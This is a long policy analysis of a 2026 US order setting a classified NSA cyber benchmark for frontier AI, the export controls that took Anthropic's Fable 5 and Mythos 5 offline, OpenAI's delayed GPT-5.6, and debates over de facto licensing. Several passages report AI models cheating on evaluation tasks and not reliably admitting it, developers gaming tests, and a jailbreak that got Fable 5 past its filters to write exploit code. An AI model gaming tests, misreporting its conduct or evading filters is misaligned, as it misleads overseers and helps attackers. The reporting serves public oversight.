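A published test soon stops measuring what it was built to measure. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and once a task is public, people post solutions to it. A later model may then pass from memory, which can happen without developers intending it or being able to tell. A model that can search the internet during the test could look up the answer. Officials would then designate models for skills the models lacked, and could no longer compare one year's models with the next year's.

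Deliberate gaming is a bigger danger. A developer that had the tasks and the threshold could train its model to fail a few tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. It might not even need to do that, because a model can fall short of the threshold by chance. In the 40-task example, a model with a true rate of 65% does so one time in five. If its developer could test five slightly different versions itself, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one would fall short, and the developer could submit that one. Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from choosing a version this way.

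The tasks could also help attackers directly. Irregular runs one suite on real software and hardware, where success means finding previously unknown flaws. Publishing such a task before the maker has fixed the flaw would put the product's users at risk. The NSA has even more reason to be careful, since its most realistic tests might imitate military networks or draw on methods it uses against foreign governments. Even harmless-looking tasks would help a hostile state train its own hacking model, because that training requires tasks whose success can be checked automatically.

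A separate reason to keep the threshold secret is that publishing it would give a foreign government an idea of what level of attack American officials consider dangerous, and perhaps of what they think American networks can withstand.

These are serious arguments, and AISI's practice supports the main one. Like Irregular, AISI keeps its cyber tasks private. But it publishes budgets, numbers of attempts and results, which suggests that tasks can stay secret even if the method is public. The comparison is limited because AISI does not designate models, so developers have less to gain from gaming its tests than from gaming the NSA's.

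The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker, because a company that has never seen the tasks can do little with the number. How much a foreign government could learn from the number depends on the tasks, and only people with access to them can judge that.

### What outsiders cannot check

Ordinary errors can distort a test's results. Agents run on many pieces of software, and a bug in any of them can break a task, which then looks in the results like a task the model could not solve. An error can also make a task easier, as the set-up error in Zero Energy did. AISI found and published that error. If the NSA made the same one, a developer would see only that its model was covered.

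It is harder to tell whether a high score reflects real hacking ability. In July AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat, meaning it went outside the rules of a task. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. If cheating turned four failures into passes in the 40-task example, a model with a true pass rate of 55% would score like one with a pass rate of 65%, and its chance of designation would rise from 32% to 80%.

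A model that gets its answer by breaking into the testing software has shown some of the skill that worries officials, so it is not obvious that the NSA should discard those runs. Reasonable testers could disagree about how to count them, and developers cannot find out what the NSA decided.

Unequal treatment would be the hardest fault to detect. Suppose testers gave one company's model 2.5 million tokens per task and a rival's 50 million, or left the filters on for only one model. Both companies would hear that they had taken the same test. Testers also improve their methods over time, so even without favouritism, a model tested in December may get a better scaffold than one tested in August. With published budgets and settings, a company could at least spot the discrepancy and ask for a new test.

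### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The United States used to publish this kind of information. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, houses a small testing centre that began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In December 2024, US AISI (2024) and its British counterpart published their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The report had sections on how they built the agent, how often they repeated tasks, and how they scored results and presented uncertainty. The American cyber tests used Cybench, a public set of tasks that other researchers could also try.

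By 2026 the centre had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). About a week after Trump signed the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of leading models' capabilities. The Journal cited several people familiar with the matter. No written instruction is public, so its exact scope is unclear.

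CAISI did not stop publishing immediately. In the second half of July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On another set of 41 tasks, leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder. The instruction may have applied only to reports on American models, or officials may have made an exception for joint work with Britain. Either way, the government published a comparison that made American models look strong, which also revealed some information about their hacking ability.

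In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that the centre was still not publishing its research. Its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

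Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials were to move there. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. If the centre still published its reports, researchers could compare them with AISI's results for the same models and look for signs of interference.

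## What happened to the first models reviewed

The government began holding back models in June, while the agencies were still working on the test and the framework. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to delay three. These early cases show little about where the NSA's threshold lies, but any company thinking of declining a review today knows that the government has already used export controls against Anthropic.

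### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both used the same underlying model, with different protections. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the early-access scheme Anthropic had started in April. Officials must have expected the release, because the US government had helped test Fable 5's protections in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

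Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad, because the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The immediate cause was a phone call on 11 June between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's protections, and Amazon had told Anthropic. Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during the call, which was about something else, and the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.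 Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a ban.

The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models, and by 10 pm it had taken them offline.

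Accounts differ on when that day Anthropic had 90 minutes. Herrera and Nolan put the deadline before the letter. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said it had 90 minutes "to comply", which sounds more like a deadline that followed the letter. Anthropic says the controls took effect immediately. The difference affects how much warning the company had but not what it could do in that time, because the fix that eventually satisfied officials took more than two weeks.

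The letter restricted only foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

### The power behind the letter

According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story, the letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any "foreign person". It explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

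Export controls usually apply to items on a published list. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a faster method that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions in the letter. One concerns military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision fits the letter neatly, since the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use and applied to civilians from countries such as Denmark as well as to Russian officers.

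To reach foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which an American engineer who shows controlled source code to a Russian colleague in Boston can be treated as having exported it to Russia. But the rule requires a "release" of technology, and it is doubtful that using a chatbot counts. A user of Fable 5 types a question and reads the reply, without seeing the model's parameters or code. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

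The government's best answer is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so access can leak some of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from them to the source code. If that possibility does not make handing over a program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make answering questions a release. The essay calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

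Congress knew little more than the public. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House described what they believed the legal basis to be, citing "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" as their sources.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He called the two models "Covered Models", which looks like a label for the models in the letter rather than a reference to the order's "covered frontier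 model", a category the agencies had not yet defined.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 18 full days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The filter also interrupts more harmless programming work, and blocked requests go to an older model.

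The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the government removed access to abilities that anybody could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Officials have not published an analysis. They told the company that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, and according to Axios, the administration's position was that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

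Officials had some reason to worry about a minor jailbreak. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the filters kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. A technique that gets a harmless request past the filters might help someone develop a technique that gets a harmful request past them. Anthropic admits that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a demand for perfect filters would probably have kept Fable 5 off the market permanently.

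The order's capability test would also have fit this case poorly, because the government objected to the filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so they would get the same score with the filters off.

The terms of the return went beyond the filter. A letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters and summarised by DW, linked the lifting of the controls to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's own longer list included early government access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the protections around them. The company also promised to report serious jailbreaks promptly, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and set aside a large amount of computing power for government research. Some of this was already happening. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had spent the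 two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a vague term that could cover nearly any condition.

### The customer who sued

On 23 June the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech sued the government in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the June directive (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claims a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argues that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statutes, and that Fable 5 and its replies are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from one kind of presidential trade restriction.

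The current status of the case is unclear, and press coverage seems to have ended in June. The controls ended a week after Legion filed, so the government could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, because no live dispute remains. Legion could answer that a defendant normally can't avoid a ruling by stopping conduct it is free to resume. The government might also point out that the letter never barred Americans from using Fable 5, and that Anthropic chose to shut off everyone. That is accurate, but Anthropic had almost no other way to comply that evening.

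A ruling on whether access to a model is an export would matter far more than Legion's losses. Without one, every developer in the order's "voluntary" process has to guess whether Commerce could lawfully send it the same letter.

### OpenAI's delay

The government turned to OpenAI before Anthropic's models were available again. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

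OpenAI's published results partly support that. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's 26 June announcement, reports that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, roughly matches Mythos Preview on a benchmark of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. But Sol stayed below the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale because it found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers without turning them into a complete working attack. The limited release also covered the two cheaper models, one of which, Terra, OpenAI describes as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. It is unclear whether officials asked for all three or OpenAI preferred to launch them together.

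Altman posted that the limited preview was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to "this kind of government access process" as a long-term default but called the delay the best route to a wide release. It also gave its own reason for releasing in phases, which is that no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the models while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released all three models on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

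Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman did not say what the "many changes" were. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next one to go more smoothly.

### Later releases

The next model reviewed was GPT-6 Astra, and in early September Altman called its review a "productive process". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that he said this at a G20 meeting where Lutnick interviewed him, a setting in which he was unlikely to criticize the review. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, so by the company's own measure it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6.

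Astra too went first to a limited group, but this time through OpenAI's own programme, Daybreak Access, and most paying customers were due to get the model within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that OpenAI had itself already slowed the release for more safety testing. It is not public how much of the remaining delay was due to the government, or whether officials had to clear the members of Daybreak Access.

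There is even less evidence about Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic promised early access in June, so a review of Fable 5.2 is likely if officials thought it a significant advance. A lack of news would prove little about either model, because section 3 of the order does not require anyone to announce a review or a designation. If VandeHei is right about the rejected models, some reviews have gone much worse than Astra's.

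### Who gets early access

Several lists of approved organisations were in circulation by the end of June, and they are easy to confuse.

| List | Size | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | 12 launch partners, then about 40 more US software companies | Consulted about the later group |
| Mythos Preview, some weeks before the June directive | 111 organisations, many of them overseas | Approved Anthropic's list |
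| Mythos 5, 26 June | More than 100 US institutions | Named them in the annex to Lutnick's letter |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 organisations | Approved them |

The figure of about 100 trusted partners refers to the third list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that this list included major companies and government agencies. It listed exceptions to export controls on one model and predated the framework, so it doesn't indicate how many trusted partners a covered frontier model has today. The second list's similar total of 111 organisations is probably a coincidence, since many of them were foreign.

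The second list also led to the only publicly known dispute over partners. After officials approved the list, Anthropic told them that it had added about 50 organisations. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Foreign links are thus a known reason for rejecting a partner, but it is unknown what a foreign firm would have to prove to overcome the objection.

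OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its own partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it just informed officials. The law firm Steptoe describes about 20 "White House-approved organizations", an unpublished list and no way to apply. The emails listed in court also point to approval, because officials cleared partners in them and the earliest is dated the day before the GPT-5.6 preview.

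The partial return of Mythos 5 most benefits large, well-connected organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, summed it up in *The Once And Future Fable #5* in the style of a drug advertisement: "Ask if being in a top institution is right for you." A small hospital with outdated software may need Mythos 5 more than a bank with 500 security engineers, but the hospital is less likely to be on the access list and cannot apply to join it.

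### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to everyone else. With no public rules, he argues, a president could give one party's national committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. This is a hypothetical, and he has no evidence that anything like it has happened. In *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

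The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. This complaint differs from Conner's and is in some ways more serious. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the conditions, meet them and demand an answer, whereas OpenAI faced a similar delay with no conditions to read.

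The White House's reply starts with the order's disclaimer. Just Security went further and predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in statute. Courts may well do so if a case reaches judgment. But a company losing customers every day will usually settle with the government long before a judge rules. The Anthropic controls ended through negotiation after 18 days, one week after Legion filed its suit.

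Defenders can also point out that the companies agreed. OpenAI chose to cooperate, and Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before the Anthropic directive. This weakens Conner's claim that OpenAI gave way because of what had happened to Anthropic, although previewing a model for officials is a much smaller concession than delaying it. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute creates it and the process is transparent and fair, but that is a different system from the one it faced in June.

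The delays were short too. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department worked through its concerns about Mythos 5 in two weeks, and GPT-5.6 took about as long. The security concern was real enough that Conner himself accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. These are good arguments that the government behaved reasonably, but they don't settle whether it required permission, because a licence can take only 13 days and serve a good purpose.

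Reddy writes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the order's "voluntary" system to shape the release terms of two models within weeks. That seems loosely right for GPT-5.6, though the framework was unfinished. It is wrong for Anthropic, which faced a licence requirement under export-control law, with penalties. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer its best models to most of the world's population.

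Whether OpenAI was free to refuse review of GPT-5.6 depends largely on what Lutnick told Altman. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say he called to warn Altman against releasing the model without approval from government agencies. Axios reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had "tested and approved" it. Neither account includes a threat, but with Anthropic's models still offline, Lutnick didn't need to make one. A record of the call, or a draft export-control letter addressed to OpenAI, would show whether the company would have faced consequences for refusing.

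The "many changes" would also be good evidence. They were advice if OpenAI could have rejected some of them and still launched on the same day, but conditions, whatever the White House calls them, if CAISI or Lutnick held the release until the company had made them. The same test applies to the partners, since a request leaves OpenAI free to add a twenty-first organisation that officials dislike.

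The clearest evidence of whether the process is voluntary would come from a developer declining the review for a model as capable as GPT-5.6. The White House could fairly call the process voluntary if the developer launched on its own date and heard nothing further from Commerce, but not if a letter like Anthropic's arrived on the evening of the launch.

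## How the criteria can be changed later

The order does not require each government review to use the same test. Officials can replace the benchmark's tasks, move the threshold or widen the category, and the president can replace the order. Altman expected OpenAI's next review to go more smoothly than the one for GPT-5.6, which would follow if the next review used the same test.

| Change | Who can make it | Whom they must tell | Effect on models already released |
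|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark tasks | Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Nobody outside government | Officials could retest them |
| Moved threshold | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Nobody outside government | They could become covered, or stop being covered |
| Wider category: open-weight models | The officials who run the framework | Nobody, although developers must hear of it to take part | None in practice, once people have downloaded them |
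| Wider category: new risks | The president, for the order's own definition; officials, for what the framework asks companies to volunteer | The public, if the president amends the order | Same as for a moved threshold |
| New or revoked order | The president | Normally the public, after signing | Depends on what powers other laws give |

### What "develop and maintain" permits

The order published by the White House directs the three departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark needs maintenance because models become too capable for it, as happened immediately with AISI's Zero Energy range. The word "maintain" therefore clearly allows officials to replace easy tasks with harder ones.

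It is less clear that "maintain" covers the threshold. The sentence continues with "determine the threshold", which could be part of the process that the departments maintain or a separate task that was due within 60 days. The second reading would make the threshold look permanent, but the order still wouldn't forbid the director of the NSA from determining it again. A fixed threshold would also make little sense alongside a test that changes.

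Changing the tasks usually means changing the threshold too. Suppose a model solves 26 of 40 tasks and the threshold is 24. Officials replace ten tasks that every leading model solves with ten harder ones, and the model solves three of those. Its score falls to 19, so it is no longer covered, even though it is as dangerous as before. To keep it covered, officials would have to lower the threshold to 19 or less. A developer who heard only that the threshold had dropped from 24 to 19 would think the government had become stricter. Officials can work out the right threshold by running several older models on both sets of tasks, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

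The one firm limit on what "maintain" allows is that the process must be for assessing "advanced cyber capabilities", so officials could not add a biology test without going beyond the order. They could still ask companies to volunteer models for biology tests under the framework, and a company that wanted good relations with the government might well agree.

The order also has no rule for models under review. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, might ask about its model Heron in December and be told that it is not covered. If the director lowered the threshold on 15 January, the order would not settle whether Larkspur could rely on the December answer for its February launch, or whether anyone had to tell the company about the change. The order includes no procedure for ending a designation when the threshold rises.

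Designating a model already on sale would have little direct effect, because the government access and the choice of partners in section 3 come before release. Updates are a bigger problem for developers, because the order applies to models "under development" but does not specify when a new version of an old product counts. After the threshold is lowered, a minor update to a two-year-old model could start a 30-day review even if it did not improve the model's hacking ability.

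### Changing the order

Only the president can amend or revoke the order, and he can do it in a day. Trump replaced Biden's AI order three days after revoking it, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Amending or revoking an order is normally the most visible kind of change, because the government publishes executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal. Order 14409 appeared there three days after Trump signed it.

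But a president may not have to announce every departure from an order. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that, according to a classified Justice Department opinion, a president who departs from an earlier executive order has simply modified or waived it and need not issue a new one. On that view, Trump could privately tell the NSA to test for biological risks while the published order still mentioned only cyber capabilities.

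Developers could still face restrictions if the order were revoked. The June controls on Anthropic's models rested on export-control law, so the government could have imposed them without the order.

### Open-weight models

Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Mitchell also reported that national security and the document's evolving nature were given as reasons for keeping the framework secret. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relayed a similar account, in which exempt models might face review after a breakthrough in their capabilities.

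A week later, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED story, described a firmer plan, citing sources who thought officials would almost certainly revise the framework. A White House official expected it to cover open models within months, once they matched the "frontier" capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to the same account, the administration had hoped to set its guidelines just once, but the models were improving so fast that officials had to update the guidelines in real time.

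The comparison with Mythos and GPT-5.6 is more useful to a developer than "state-of-the-art" because others can test those products. But it may already be out of date. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open models, so one should match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between August and November 2026. An open model should match GPT-5.6, which went on general sale in July, between November 2026 and February 2027. American open models may take longer, since several of the strongest open models are Chinese.

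According to 凤凰网, some officials worried that if only closed models could get official recognition, businesses would become wary of open models, even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to build them. But the same officials recognised that a test lasting up to 30 days could also hold back development.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework does not apply to open models after their release, so any extension would have to apply before then. The government would need other tools for the Chinese models already in use. Axios lists several that the administration has considered, including an official warning against using the models and the Entity List, which bars unlicensed trade with the organisations named on it.

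### What has changed since August

As of early December, no official had announced that the framework covered open models. That is weak evidence that it doesn't cover them, because officials could amend the unpublished framework without announcing it.

Even the companies involved might struggle to spot an amendment. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that they had received a draft and sent back edits. When the White House presented the final text in early August, it did not let them scan or photograph it. A company may therefore have a copy of the draft but have to rely on memory for the final text. Axios' sources still did not know how the government defined a covered model, and one said the definition amounted to assuming that companies know when they are building a frontier model. A White House official said only that work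 with the industry on "implementation" was continuing.

Policies outside the framework have changed. On 29 September, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new term doesn't change any threshold. At about the same time, six AI companies signed an accord with him. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These reported subjects concern how companies run themselves rather than which models officials review.

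The task force set up to carry out the accord may have more influence over changes to the criteria. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. Under the plan, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let leading companies create a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If such a body wrote its own definition of a frontier model and the government adopted it, the largest developers would have helped decide which of their smaller rivals' models faced review. There is no sign so far that this has happened.

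### Public notice and its exceptions

To change a binding rule, a federal agency normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposal, invites public comment, considers the comments and publishes a final rule with an explanation, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This often takes a year or more. Wilson Sonsini expected the government to define covered models through a classified intelligence process instead, and the Act has several exceptions that could allow this.

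The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Trump could sign or amend the order without asking for public comments. The departments that carry out the order are agencies, so they need an exception to skip that step.

The Act exempts rules to the extent that they involve a military function. This exemption fits the benchmark and the threshold well, since the NSA is part of the Department of War and the test measures the ability to attack computer networks. It fits the commercial parts of the framework less well, such as the rules for how a developer applies or how a bank becomes a trusted partner. Courts have not treated every rule with a security purpose as military. In 1995, a federal appeals court refused to apply the exemption to rules for civilian contractors guarding a nuclear test site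 in Nevada.

A separate exception covers foreign affairs. It seems unlikely to cover an American company giving a model to American hospitals, but it could cover rules on foreign partners. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio formally declared that all federal efforts to control the transfer of technology and data across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Courts don't have to accept that declaration, but officials would cite it.

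The exception for policy statements probably fits the framework best. It lets an agency announce how it intends to act without taking public comments, as long as the agency remains free to act differently. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the White House insists companies alone decide when to release their models. If companies do decide alone, the framework binds nobody and is not the kind of rule that needs public comment.

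An agency can lose the public-comment exception for policy statements if it treats its policy as binding. The Food and Drug Administration once set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion in corn for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, without taking public comments, and called it a policy statement. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), an appeals court found that the agency treated the level as binding and should have taken comments first.

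That case creates an awkward choice for the officials who run the framework. Developers want a consistent threshold, but the more consistently officials apply it, the more it resembles the aflatoxin limit. If officials remain free to make exceptions, they can more easily avoid public comment, but the threshold becomes less useful to developers. The military exception might let the NSA avoid this choice for the threshold, though probably not for the whole framework.

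The government doesn't need these arguments for export controls, because Congress exempted them from the Act's rulemaking requirements in 2018. That is why Lutnick could impose and change the controls on Anthropic's models by letter.

### Limits on retroactive rules

Agencies generally cannot make retroactive rules without clear permission from Congress. The Supreme Court established this in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), after the health department issued a formula for hospital costs in 1984 and applied it to 1981, which required hospitals to pay money back. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Court explained that a law is retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to completed events, but not merely because it upsets someone's plans.

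These limits would give AI developers little protection. If a developer released a model in February and the government adopted a stricter binding rule in May, officials could not fine the company for the February release, but they could probably restrict what it did from June onwards. A closed model runs on its developer's servers each time someone uses it, so a restriction on future use can shut down the whole product. The June controls on Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market this way, although they didn't make the three days of sales before the letter unlawful.

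A developer could challenge a change in the criteria by arguing that officials had ignored the money it spent in reliance on the old rule. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and may have to explain it more fully when people have relied on the old policy. This argument would be hard to make against a classified threshold, because the developer could hardly show that it had relied on a number it didn't know.

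### The chip threshold that Nvidia designed around

US controls on AI chips show what can happen when a government publishes its threshold. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to China if they had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The data transfer rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

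Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and transferred data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. The rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so the A800 did not need a licence.

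In October 2023, BIS dropped the transfer rate from the rule, so a score of 4,800 or more was enough to require a licence. The A800 now needed one, although the chip itself had not changed. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, BIS also required a licence for chips with scores as low as 1,600 if the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres was at least 5.92. The A800, with an area of 826 square millimetres, came to about 6.04, so it needed a licence under this test too.

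| | Performance score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Licence needed for China, October 2022 | Licence needed for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |

The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips. Chinese companies kept the A800s they had already bought. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the new rule began. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 by letter instead of waiting for a new published threshold.

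### What secrecy would have changed

If BIS had kept its figures secret, Nvidia would not have known how far to slow the A100. To be safe, it might have cut the transfer rate to 200 GB/s or cut the performance as well, and Chinese buyers would have got a worse chip. This is the regulator's best argument for secrecy, and the strongest evidence for it is that Nvidia was able to sell the A800 for a year.

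Keeping the threshold secret would have helped only if BIS refused to answer questions about which chips needed a licence. Suppose Nvidia knew that a chip with a rate of 600 needed one and a chip with a rate of 400 did not. It could have asked about a chip at 500, then about one at the middle of whichever half remained, and three answers would have narrowed the gap from 200 to 25. Hiding a threshold from the public also does not stop a company that knows it from designing around it, and BIS had already given Nvidia a good idea of the threshold. In August 2022, six weeks before the rule, it privately told the company that the A100 and chips with roughly equivalent performance would need licences.

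The order also lets developers ask questions, but repeated questions would reveal less about a model than about a chip. A developer can't calculate its model's score in advance, the way Nvidia could calculate its chip's figures. For the same reason, publishing the NSA's threshold alone would not let a developer do what Nvidia did.

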